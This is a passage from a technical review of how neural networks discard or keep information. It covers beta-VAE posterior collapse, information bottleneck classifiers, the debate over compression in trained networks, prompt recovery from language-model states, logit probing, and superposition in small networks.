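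*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) solves the linear case for any beta. The solution shows how limiting rate differs from limiting width. A noiseless code with only two latents would also lose the two weakest components, but it would reproduce the other two at full size. A rate penalty shrinks the remaining components too. At a water level of 1, for instance, the decoder on average reproduces the component of variance 4 at three quarters of its true size.

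They also tested the thresholds on a non-linear VAE with five latents, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The theory predicted that the five strongest components would vanish one by one as beta passed 2.57, 2.84, 3.25, 3.74 and 5.12. As beta rose, the generated digits became blurrier and more alike, until the model produced the same image every time.

More data cannot make a VAE keep a component that is below the water level. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) studies a linear VAE that has to find one signal in noisy data. With s at 1, the VAE collapses whenever beta exceeds the combined variance of the signal and the noise, however many examples it has. Below that threshold, the number of examples matters. With too few, the VAE can miss the signal and fit the noise instead, and getting close to the optimal code at high rates takes a relatively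 large dataset.

Later work connects the linear theory to ordinary, non-linear VAEs. Nakagawa, Kato and Suzuki (2020), in *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding*, interpret β/2 as the distortion that a VAE allows in each component of a suitably curved coordinate system. This would explain why a large beta leaves only the broad features of an image. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, find that the fully collapsed state of an ordinary VAE becomes stable when s exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction, the same condition as in the linear case. They conclude that collapse is not merely a failure of training.

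Training can still make it worse. Lucas and colleagues trained non-linear VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST, and at first they kept s fixed:

| Decoder noise variance s | Collapsed latents | Average KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 29 |
| 1 | 27% | 125 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 369 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 696 |

The theory predicts this trend. Lucas and colleagues then let the networks learn s during training, from five different starting values. All the networks ended with nearly the same s, between 1.18 and 1.32, yet the share of collapsed latents ranged from 23% to 74%. The water level can't account for such a large difference. They suspect that some networks got stuck in poor solutions.

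A VAE that learns s can still collapse, even when training works perfectly. Wang and Ziyin proved that for some datasets, even with s learned, the best linear VAE is completely collapsed when beta is 1 or more.

### A latent for a rare feature

Suppose one image in a thousand contains an extra dot, and a VAE uses one latent to signal it. When there is no dot, the latent can output standard noise, which has a KL of zero. When there is a dot, the encoder has to shift the mean far enough for the signal to stand out from that noise. A shift to 5 has a KL of 12.5 nats. If the decoder then receives a value of 5, the odds that there is a dot are about 270 to 1.

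The latent improves the objective if it lowers the reconstruction error on images with a dot by more than about 12.5β nats. The dot's frequency matters here only because a rarer dot needs a larger shift to give the same odds. If one image in a million has a dot, the latent must shift to about 6.2, with a KL of 19.4 nats.

For a dot that appears in one image in a thousand, the VAE's penalty averages 0.018 bits per image, while the dot's entropy is 0.0114 bits. The penalty therefore overstates the rate of this feature, but by less than a factor of two. Learning to use the latent at all may be a bigger obstacle, because networks usually train on small batches of images, and about 90% of batches of 100 would contain no dot.

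Even if the network learned a latent for the dot, the usual test for collapse could wrongly count it as collapsed. Lucas and colleagues count a latent as collapsed if its KL is close to zero on at least 99% of images. The dot's latent would have a KL of zero on 99.9% of images, so it would meet this criterion even if it detected every dot.

### Equal scores at different rates

So far, the decoder has needed the latents to draw anything better than an average image. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, examined what happens when it doesn't. (The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is the standard objective of an ordinary VAE.) They plotted models on a plane with the average KL, R, on one axis and the reconstruction error, D, on the other. If H is the entropy of the images, then

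H − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R

The right-hand part is the bound from the beginning of this section. The left-hand part holds because a decoder can only reconstruct an image as well as the information it receives allows. Together, the two parts mean that D + R cannot be lower than H.

An ordinary VAE minimizes D + R. With powerful enough networks, it can reach any point on the line D + R = H, and all these points have the same score. They range from latents that record the whole image to latents that record nothing, in which case the decoder has only learned what images in general look like.

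The second outcome is possible with a decoder that generates an image pixel by pixel. During training, such a decoder can use the true values of earlier pixels to predict each new one. Given the top half of a digit, it can often predict the rest without using the latents.

Alemi and colleagues trained 12 VAE designs on MNIST with a range of betas. One design with a pixel-by-pixel decoder gave these results:

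| Beta | R (nats) | D (nats) | D + R (nats) | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Almost exact |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | Same digit in the same style |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Same digit and stroke width, but other details vary |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input |

The scores in the last two rows differ by less than 0.4%, but the latents at a beta of 1.0 encode which digit the image shows, while those at 1.1 encode practically nothing. Given an 8, the model trained at 1.1 drew a convincing 3. A researcher who looked only at the score, or at the quality of newly generated images, could easily miss the difference, so Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting rate and distortion separately.

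The KL in the first row is also much larger than the rate. The lowest D + R in any of their runs was 80.2 nats, which is an upper bound on the entropy of the images, so at most 80.2 of the 156 nats can be information about the image.

Lowering beta below 1 is the simplest way to make such a model use its latents, but it does not always work. In a small artificial example, Alemi and colleagues generated data from a hidden yes/no variable, and each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about it. Their networks were flexible enough to model the data perfectly with or without latents. Training with the standard objective gave a rate of 0.0002 nats. When they aimed for a rate of 0.5 nats, the same networks reached 0.4999 and recovered the two hidden groups almost perfectly. Adjusting beta would not have been enough, because a range of rates can be equally good at the same beta.

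Tracing the trade-off curve usually requires training a separate model for each value of beta. *Multi-Rate VAE* (Bae, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) obtains the whole curve from a single training run.

### Selecting features and arranging them

Much of the early interest in beta-VAEs came from a different property, disentanglement, in which each latent responds to only one feature. Burgess and colleagues compared two VAEs on images of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. At a beta of 1, the code spread the two coordinates over four latents, and a small change in one latent sometimes made the blob jump or produced two blobs. At a beta of 150, the code used two latents, and small changes in either moved the blob smoothly.

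Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that images alone cannot guarantee such a result. Suppose that horizontal position h and vertical position v are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. Then (h + v)/√2 and (h − v)/√2 are also independent and follow that bell curve. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same images, so nothing in the images indicates which pair of variables is the true one. They showed that an equivalent mixture exists for any set of two or more independent continuous factors.

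"A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation" reports on more than 14,000 models, trained using six methods on eight datasets. The random seed and the training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. The study found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels for the true features.

This result is a serious problem for interpreting each latent as a single concept. But it concerns only how a code arranges features, because reversible mixing leaves the mutual information unchanged. The main dSprites experiment showed which features a limited code transmits first. It could not have shown disentanglement, because the model received the features already separated.

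The theorem allows for some property of the model or the data to favour one arrangement, and VAEs have such a property. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this preference to the noise that the standard encoder adds to each latent independently. The noise pushes the decoder to give different latents perpendicular effects on the image, much as in principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions in which data vary most. For linear VAEs, Lucas and colleagues proved that the best solution recovers the principal components themselves, as long as the components' variances differ.

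Two components with variances of 16 and 4 illustrate why. With beta and s both at 1 and each latent encoding one component, the best noise variance is 1/16 for the first latent and 1/4 for the second. If each latent were instead an equal mixture of the two components, the best noise would be correlated between the latents. The standard encoder cannot produce correlated noise, so the mixed code scores about 0.22 nats worse. If both components had a variance of 16, mixing them would not change the score.

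Horizontal and vertical position have equal variances in dSprites, so this mechanism alone does not explain why Burgess and colleagues found separate latents for them when they trained a full VAE on a coloured version of the dataset. The square range of possible positions may have helped, because its sides distinguish the horizontal and vertical directions from other directions. A principal component also need not match a human concept. For the two halves of a photograph, the components were their shared brightness and the difference between them.

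Newer methods control selection and arrangement separately. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, use an objective with a target capacity, which limits how much information gets through, and a separate penalty on dependence between the latents. Because results vary between runs, they train each model several times and match up the latents before interpreting them. They also score the separation of the latents without labels for the true features, so they can study real datasets where those features are unknown, although the theorem still applies.

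### When pixel error discards what a task needs

Even a perfectly arranged code may lack features its user needs. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a VAE as the vision system of an agent that learned to play video games. They trained the VAE separately, on reconstruction alone. It reproduced irrelevant brick patterns on the side walls in the shooting game Doom, but failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered to the task in a car-racing game.

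Both failures are what one would expect from an objective that includes no information about the task. They come from different games, though, so they don't show that a single code kept bricks but discarded road.

Ha and Schmidhuber suggested training the VAE together with a network that predicts rewards, which would favour the parts of the image that affect the agent's score, but the VAE might then need retraining for each new task. In information bottleneck terms, their suggestion moves the target Y from the image towards the reward. Classifiers trained with a variational bottleneck use only the label as the target.

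A milder bottleneck can also help when the later task is unknown. Sankarapandian and Kulis tested their method on glitches, bursts of interference that can hide or imitate signals in gravitational-wave detectors. They trained VAEs on images of 22 kinds of glitch without using the labels, then trained linear classifiers to identify the kind from the latents. Accuracy was 61% with a fixed beta and 82% when beta fell to 1 during training. The weaker final penalty probably explains much of the gain, though the latents may also have become easier for a linear classifier to use.

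How much a bottleneck discards also depends on how redundant the data are. Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to be similar, so a code can leave out a lot and still rebuild most of the picture. Lang and colleagues argue that tables with a separate measurement in each column often have much less redundancy. Strong penalties that work well on images may then remove useful information, so Lang and colleagues recommend a larger target capacity for tables.

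Two papers from 2025 use beta-VAEs to study limited capacity in perception and memory. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* applies one to number sense, the ability to judge quantities. *A compressed code for memory discrimination* measures how much detail each image loses to compression by averaging its reconstruction error over a range of betas. A score for each image can reveal an unusual image that the code reconstructs badly, even when the average error over the dataset is low.

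## How much of their input classifiers and language models discard

A beta-VAE has to reconstruct its whole input, but a classifier needs only the information that helps it predict the label, and a language model needs only what helps it predict the words that follow. In principle, both could discard most of their input. Classifiers trained with a penalty on rate discard a lot. Researchers have argued since 2017 about whether networks trained without the penalty do the same, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as losing information.

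### A classifier trained to discard

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, built a classifier with the same kind of noisy latents as a VAE, but its decoder predicts the label instead of rebuilding the image. Training minimizes

−log q(y|z) + β × KL

where q(y|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct label. The KL is the same penalty as in a beta-VAE. The objective is a bound on the information bottleneck, because an imperfect decoder can only underestimate the relevance of the code and the KL can only overestimate its rate.

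An ordinary network misclassified 1.38% of MNIST test digits. With 256 noisy latents and a beta of 0.001, the error fell to 1.13%. At smaller betas, the encoder removed almost all the noise and the network overfitted.

The best results came with betas between 0.001 and 0.01, where the KL was roughly 10 to 100 bits. That is more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit, but the code did not necessarily keep much other information. Suppose a code has one latent for each digit, shifts the mean of the correct digit's latent to 5 and leaves the others as pure noise. This code records only the digit, yet its KL is 12.5 nats, or 18 bits.

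A version with only two latent dimensions shows more directly what the network dropped. Alemi and colleagues plotted its codes for 1,000 test images. At a beta of 0.1, the noise around each code was wide enough to cover the codes of many other images of the same digit. An observer could usually tell from a code which digit the image showed, but not which image it was. At higher betas, the codes for different digits eventually merged.

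With 256 latents, the error rate rose sharply once beta passed about 0.01, and the code's rate fell below the 3.3 bits needed to identify the digit. Training probably failed to find a better code that was available, as it did in the end-to-end networks of Tavakoli and Bose. In theory, the best code for these images keeps the digit at any beta below 1. The overstated rate doesn't explain the failure either, because a code with one latent per digit would have a penalty of 12.5β nats and would remove nearly all of the 2.3 nats of classification loss that come from guessing, so it beats an empty code until beta reaches about 0.18.

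### The claim that ordinary networks compress

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that networks discard irrelevant information even when the training objective does not require it. They trained small classifiers on artificial data, with inputs of 12 binary digits (4,096 possible inputs) and yes-or-no labels. The labelling rule divided the inputs into 64 groups and treated all inputs in a group alike, so a summary of the 12-bit input needed at most 6 bits to keep all the information about the label.

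The networks had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Each hidden neuron applied the tanh function, which squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. To estimate how much a layer revealed about the input, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins and calculated the mutual information between the input and the bin numbers.

They found two phases of training. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer compression phase, which began when the training error was already small, the layers lost information about the input. By the end, the layers were on or very close to the information bottleneck bound.

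They attributed the compression to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. They also believed that compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit. If so, the information bottleneck would explain much of why deep learning works.

### What the bins measured

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the two phases with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019). The compression phase disappeared when they replaced tanh with the more common ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using a different estimator of mutual information.

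A single neuron is enough to explain the effect. Suppose a neuron receives 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, multiplies it by a weight and applies tanh. The weight starts small and grows during training. The bins are about 0.067 wide, as in the original experiment.

| Weight | Outputs for inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Measured information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010, 0.020, 0.030, 0.040 | 0 |
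| 0.1 | 0.100, 0.197, 0.291, 0.380 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.762, 0.964, 0.995, 0.999 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.995 and three values even closer to 1 | 0 |

At first all four outputs fall into one bin. Then they spread into four bins, and finally they gather in the top bin. The measured information rises and then falls, much as it did in the full network.

The actual mutual information is 2 bits in every row. The four outputs always differ, so anyone who knows the weight can work out the input from the exact output. The remaining uncertainty H(X|Z) is therefore zero, and I(X;Z) equals H(X), which is 2 bits for four equally likely inputs. I(X;Z) also equals H(X) for any other deterministic map that gives different inputs different outputs, however close those outputs are. A computer rounds its numbers, so two outputs would coincide at a large enough weight, but its rounding is far finer than 30 bins.

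Saxe and colleagues also tested whether training on random batches causes compression. Networks trained on the full dataset at every step compressed just as much. A tanh network trained on less data compressed but still overfitted. Linear networks never compressed, yet they generalized well in one setting and badly in another. Compression of this kind is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization.

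They did find some selective forgetting in one experiment, where a linear network had 30 inputs that affected the target and 70 that did not. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, although the total information about the input did not fall. This happened while the network was still learning from the relevant inputs, not in a later phase. The calculation assumed a fixed amount of noise in the hidden layer, so the fall means that the irrelevant inputs became harder to detect above that noise.

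In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed that the fall in the curves depended on the width of the bins used to measure them. In a deterministic tanh network with a finite set of inputs, the true mutual information is constant for almost every setting of the weights. When they repeated the original measurement with narrower bins, the curves flattened out near 12 bits, the full entropy of the 4,096 inputs.

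To make the quantity meaningful, they built networks in which every hidden neuron adds real noise to its output. A little noise did almost no harm on MNIST, where networks with noise of standard deviation 0.1 averaged 51 validation errors, compared with 50 for networks without noise. In some of their noisy networks, the information about the input fell during training because the representations of inputs from the same class moved closer together, until the noise made them hard to tell apart. The same clustering occurred in deterministic networks, and the binned estimate tracked it.

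So Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had observed a real change in their networks, but it was not a loss of bits. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2019 reply to the critics, reports compression when the estimator adapts to the range of a network's activity. If that estimator still works by binning or adding noise, the compression it reports is not a loss of bits either. The ReLU networks showed no compression, even though a ReLU neuron can destroy information by giving zero for every negative input.

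### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, every layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on the tokens up to that point. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and several parts of a transformer can produce the same output from different inputs. For example, one step rescales its input to a standard size, discarding the original size.

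That does not mean the whole model merges different texts. Squaring merges 3 with −3, but it never merges two different positive numbers. Similarly, *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary inputs but can be for restricted ones. Prompts are restricted inputs because each position must hold a token from a fixed list.

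In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost always lead to different final states at the last position. ("Injective" means that no two inputs share an output.) For any two prompts, the distance between their states is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with zero volume. They found weights that give the two prompts different states, so the distance is not zero for all weights, and randomly chosen weights separate the prompts with probability 1. They also proved that gradient descent cannot move the weights onto the zero-volume set in a finite number of steps.

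The theorem guarantees that two states differ, but not by how much. Nikolaou and colleagues measured the gaps for about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no collisions. The two closest final-layer states in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart, compared with a collision threshold of 0.000001.

They also recovered prompts from hidden states. Their algorithm runs candidates for the first token through the model until one reproduces the observed state, then keeps that token and moves on to the next position. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked, but took over an hour.

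The algorithm needs the states at every position. According to the theorem, the last state alone also identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient decoding from it to future work. The theorem also treats states as exact real numbers. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state, and a single stored state is not lossless for every prompt the model can accept. Most possible prompts of that length are gibberish, though, and ordinary text needs far fewer bits per token.

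Still, recovery this accurate rules out the simple explanation that features are missing because the hidden states have lost the information. If a short prompt mentions an obscure town, the hidden states as a whole contain the mention, even if no interpretability tool can find it.

### What reaches the output

A language model finishes by giving each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely to come next. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much irrelevant information remains in the logits. They showed images to three vision-language models and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word." A perfect bottleneck for this task would keep only what affects the answer.

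One of their two image sets was CLEVR, which contains computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects. They trained linear probes to predict properties of each scene, first from the hidden states and then from different numbers of the top logits. These are the CLEVR results for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three columns give the probes' accuracy in predicting properties of the object in the question, and the last gives their average error in counting the other objects.

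| What the probe reads | Colour | Material | Size | Error in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 12% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 85% | 84% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 50% | 56% | 1.78 |
| 30–40 logits | 84% | 62% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Twice as many | 85% | 71% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Fifteen times as many | 85% | 82% | 87% | 0.84 |

The top two logits, normally those for "Yes" and "No", reveal almost nothing about the object's colour, material or size. But a few hundred logits reveal nearly as much about these properties as the hidden state does. One reason is that each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final, normalized hidden state, so each extra logit gives the probe another measurement of that state.

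Many of the questions named the colour, so a probe could recover it without any information from the image. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated the properties that the question mentioned from those that it did not. The unmentioned properties were harder to predict, but the probes still beat chance using only the 10 to 13 logits for variants of "yes" and "no", such as "Yes" and "NO".

They also added blur and other noise to the images, which often changed the answer from yes to no, so noise is relevant to the task. They say the noise level can be predicted with high accuracy from the top two logits. But the squared error on CLEVR was 0.77 or 0.78, where guessing gives 1.00, so the probes explained less than a quarter of the variance.

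Many companies let customers see the top 20 logits for each token. Given only these logits, the probes could still predict the object's size with 67% accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B. In tests on two of the properties, about 100 queries were enough to train a probe that beat chance. The logits could therefore leak details of a user's image that neither the question nor the answer mentions.

### Measuring compression in language models

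Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Learning is Forgetting*. They argue that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is lossy compression that approaches the information bottleneck bound.

Sorting each neuron's values into bins would take far too much memory in a large model, so they used a coarser estimate. They scaled every hidden state to the same length and compared its direction with 100 random reference directions. This gives each state 100 probabilities, which are higher for the directions closer to its own. They averaged these probabilities over all states and calculated the entropy of the result, H(Z). They then did the same for each group of states with the same current token, and subtracted the average entropy of these groups from H(Z) to estimate I(X;Z). In effect, the estimate measures how much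 one could learn about the token from a single reference direction, drawn at random according to its state's probabilities.

They estimated I(Z;Y) in the same way, with the next token as the target, and averaged both quantities across layers. They also ran versions that grouped states by sequences of two, three and four tokens.

The developers of the OLMo2 family of language models published copies saved during training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about both the input and the output rose early in training. Later, information about the input fell while information about the output held steady. The 32-billion-parameter model also went through phases of expansion and compression, but the 1-billion-parameter model moved slowly away from the bound in the second phase. A 6.9-billion-parameter model from another family, Pythia, was still expanding late in training, possibly because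 it had seen too little data.

The bound is approximate because Conklin and colleagues could not compute the true one for large vocabularies. They instead used the line where I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Z). The true bound is usually lower, as it was for the careless clerk in the first section. The line is a guaranteed limit only if X is the whole input. When X is just the current token, a state can carry more information about the next token than about the current one, because it also reflects earlier words. A ratio close to 1 is therefore not enough to show that the compression is optimal.

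The ratio was still informative about performance. Across 47 openly available models, Conklin and colleagues compared their estimates with average scores on six benchmarks:

| Estimate | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio of the second to the first | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

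For the last row, they used pairs of answers to the same prompt and estimated how much information the hidden states carried about which answer raters had preferred. The correlation of 0.76 is strong, but raters often prefer the more correct answer, as Conklin and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that can recognize correct answers should do well on both measures. On the one benchmark that tests whether models follow precise instructions, the correlation was only 0.39, and the compression ratio had no significant relationship with the score.

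### Usable information

The three studies of language models use "information" in different ways. Xu and colleagues' definition of usable information, based on what a permitted set of decoders can predict, makes the differences explicit.

| Study | What the decoder receives | What the decoder may do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Exact states at every position | Run the model on candidate tokens | Recovers every token |
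| Fedzechkina and colleagues | One hidden state or a set of logits | Form weighted sums | Recovers many irrelevant properties |
| Conklin and colleagues | One of 100 directions for each state | Anything | At most about 1 bit about the current token |

The figure of 1 bit comes from the highest estimate for any openly available model, which was 0.15 on a scale where 1 stands for log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. Even a model that recorded every token perfectly could not exceed 6.6 bits on this scale. So a model can be lossless for the first decoder and heavily compressed for the third, just as the neuron with a weight of 3 conveyed 2 bits through its exact output and none through its bin number.

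This removes the contradiction between "lossless" and "lossy", but not every disagreement. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. That is strictly true, but the model's later layers, like a probe, have limited ways of using a state, and exact recovery does not show that they can use everything in it. Conklin and colleagues, by contrast, overstate the loss when they describe models as "retaining only information in their training data relevant to their objective(s)". Even linear probes, which are among the simplest decoders, recovered the colour, size and material of objects whether or not the question mentioned them.

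Part of this conflict may come from the choice of target. The material of a sphere is irrelevant to one yes-or-no question, but a general-purpose model may need it to answer a later one. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that the right target for a general-purpose model isn't clear.

The coarseness of the 100 directions could explain more of it. Suppose that a yes/no feature, present half the time, shifts a state of 4,096 numbers by 5% of its length, always in the same direction. If little else varies in that direction, a linear probe can detect the feature almost perfectly and recover nearly a full bit. But the shift barely changes the state's similarity to random reference directions, so it would add less than a hundredth of a bit to the estimate used by Conklin and colleagues. A model could keep thousands of such features and still appear highly compressed.

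Rare features are harder to judge from these studies. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, including ten random sequences of tokens, which almost never occur in real text. The algorithm recovered these as accurately as the rest, so exact recovery does not depend on a prompt being common. However, the probes tested only common properties, such as eight colours and two materials, and the compression estimates weight each token by its frequency. If a linear probe could not read a concept that comes up once in a million prompts, none of these results would be noticeably different.

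## A small network with more features than dimensions

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so nobody can check which ones its hidden states leave out. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial features. They trained very small networks to pass these features through a layer with fewer dimensions than features, then checked which ones the layer kept. When most features were off most of the time, the networks used superposition, storing features in overlapping directions.

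### What the network keeps

The input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature that is off has the value 0, and one that is on has a random value between 0 and 1. The network has two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In the first step, every feature has its own direction in the hidden layer, and the network adds up these directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. In the second step, it reads each feature back by measuring how far h extends along that feature's direction and adding a learned bias b. The ReLU then turns negative readings into zero. Training minimizes

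Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The researchers choose the importances, which are separate from how often each feature is on.

In one experiment, five features of differing importance had to share two dimensions:

| How often each feature is on | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| Always | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 20% of inputs | The four most important features, as two pairs of opposite directions |
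| 10% of inputs | All five features, as a pentagon |

Without the ReLU, a network kept only as many features as it had dimensions, however rare the features were. The ReLU lets two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. When one is on, it pushes the reading of the other below zero, and the ReLU sets that reading to zero. Directions that partly agree are more of a problem, because one feature then produces a small false reading of the other. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) calls this harmful interference.

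Later work supports the basic result. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a replication in which networks with one dimension per feature did not use superposition at any of seven levels of sparsity. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the error of similar networks, and the bounds are tight when features are very rare.

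### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, a network has one dimension for two independent, equally important yes/no features, f₁ and f₂, which are on with probabilities p₁ and p₂. It can store them in opposite directions, as h = f₁ − f₂, then read the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
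| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Sharing fails only when both features are on, so its expected error is 2p₁p₂. Alternatively, the network can keep the first feature exactly and guess the average, p₂, for the second. The expected error is then p₂(1 − p₂). Sharing is better if

2p₁ < 1 − p₂

If the two features are equally common, sharing wins when each is on less than a third of the time.

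| p₁ | p₂ | Error from sharing | Error from keeping only the first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | Share |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | Share |
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.0000002 | 0.000001 | Share |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | Keep only the first |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.001 | Keep only the first |

Whether the network keeps the second feature depends on how often its partner is on. Making the second feature a hundred thousand times rarer shrinks both errors in proportion to p₂, so the network still keeps it. A partner that is on 60% of the time, however, would cancel the second feature on most of the inputs where it appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise notes that, for the same overlap, a frequent feature causes more loss than a rare one.

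The threshold of one third depends on comparing only these two solutions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the same example with equal probabilities but guess zero for the dropped feature, which gives a threshold of one half. A network that can adjust its bias can also share with less error. If each feature is on 40% of the time, plain sharing has an error of 0.32 and keeping one feature has an error of 0.24. Adding a bias of 0.31 and shortening the directions to match reduces the error of sharing to 0.22. With the best bias, sharing has a lower error than keeping one feature at any equal probability below one half.

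Elhage and colleagues also trained networks of this size on features with continuous values. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and how often the two features were on. As these settings changed, the learned solution switched abruptly between dropping the second feature, representing both features in the one dimension, and using the dimension only for the second.

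### When rarity does count against a feature

In a slightly larger network, a feature did disappear because it was rare. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, in two dimensions. The network stored them as a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the other directions moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best network left it out and stored the remaining four as two opposite pairs.

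Unlike in the two-feature case, adding the rare feature causes errors in the four common ones even on inputs where the rare one is off. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have an overlap of 0.31, so each feature produces faint false readings of its neighbours. A negative bias can remove these, but the network then underestimates any feature whose value is below 1. If the four common features were arranged as two opposite pairs, they would have no error unless two of them were on together.

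A rough calculation gives nearly the right threshold. With the bias just large enough to keep the neighbours' outputs at zero, the squared error averages about 0.032 each time a feature is on, compared with 1/3 if that feature is left out. Suppose each common feature is on with probability p and the rare one with probability r, and ignore the few inputs with two features on at once. The average error is then 0.032 × (4p + r) for the pentagon and r/3 if the network drops the rare feature. These are equal when r is about 0.42p, so the network should drop the feature once it is about 2.4 times rarer than the others.

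So rarity counts against a feature only when storing that feature degrades other features on inputs where it doesn't occur.

Correlations between features also matter. Features stored in opposite directions cancel only when both are on, so two features that never occur together can share a dimension without interfering. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tended to give such features opposite directions and to put features that always occur together at right angles. When there was no room for right angles, the networks put the co-occurring features side by side. With still less room per feature, they merged each pair into one direction, which stored the sum of the two features and lost the difference, as with the two halves of the photograph in the section on Gaussian signals.

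### Dividing up the dimensions

In larger networks, a feature can have a share of a dimension that is neither all nor nothing. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured this share, which they call capacity, as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is 1 if a direction is at right angles to all the others. It is 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair and 2/5 for each corner of a regular pentagon. The capacities of all the features can never add up to more than the number of dimensions.

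In the best allocation, capacity moves to the features it would help more until the marginal benefits are equal. Reverse water-filling divides bits among Gaussian components in the same way. A feature cannot use more than one dimension, however, so some features reach that limit while their marginal benefit is still higher than that of the others. Other features are so unimportant that even a small amount of capacity would help more elsewhere, so they get none.

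Scherlis and colleagues solved the allocation exactly for a network with a different task. It has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its features, and the weight vᵢ serves as the importance of feature i. The solution depends on kurtosis, k, which measures how much of a feature's variance comes from occasional large values. When k is above 3, the best capacity is

Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (k − 3)

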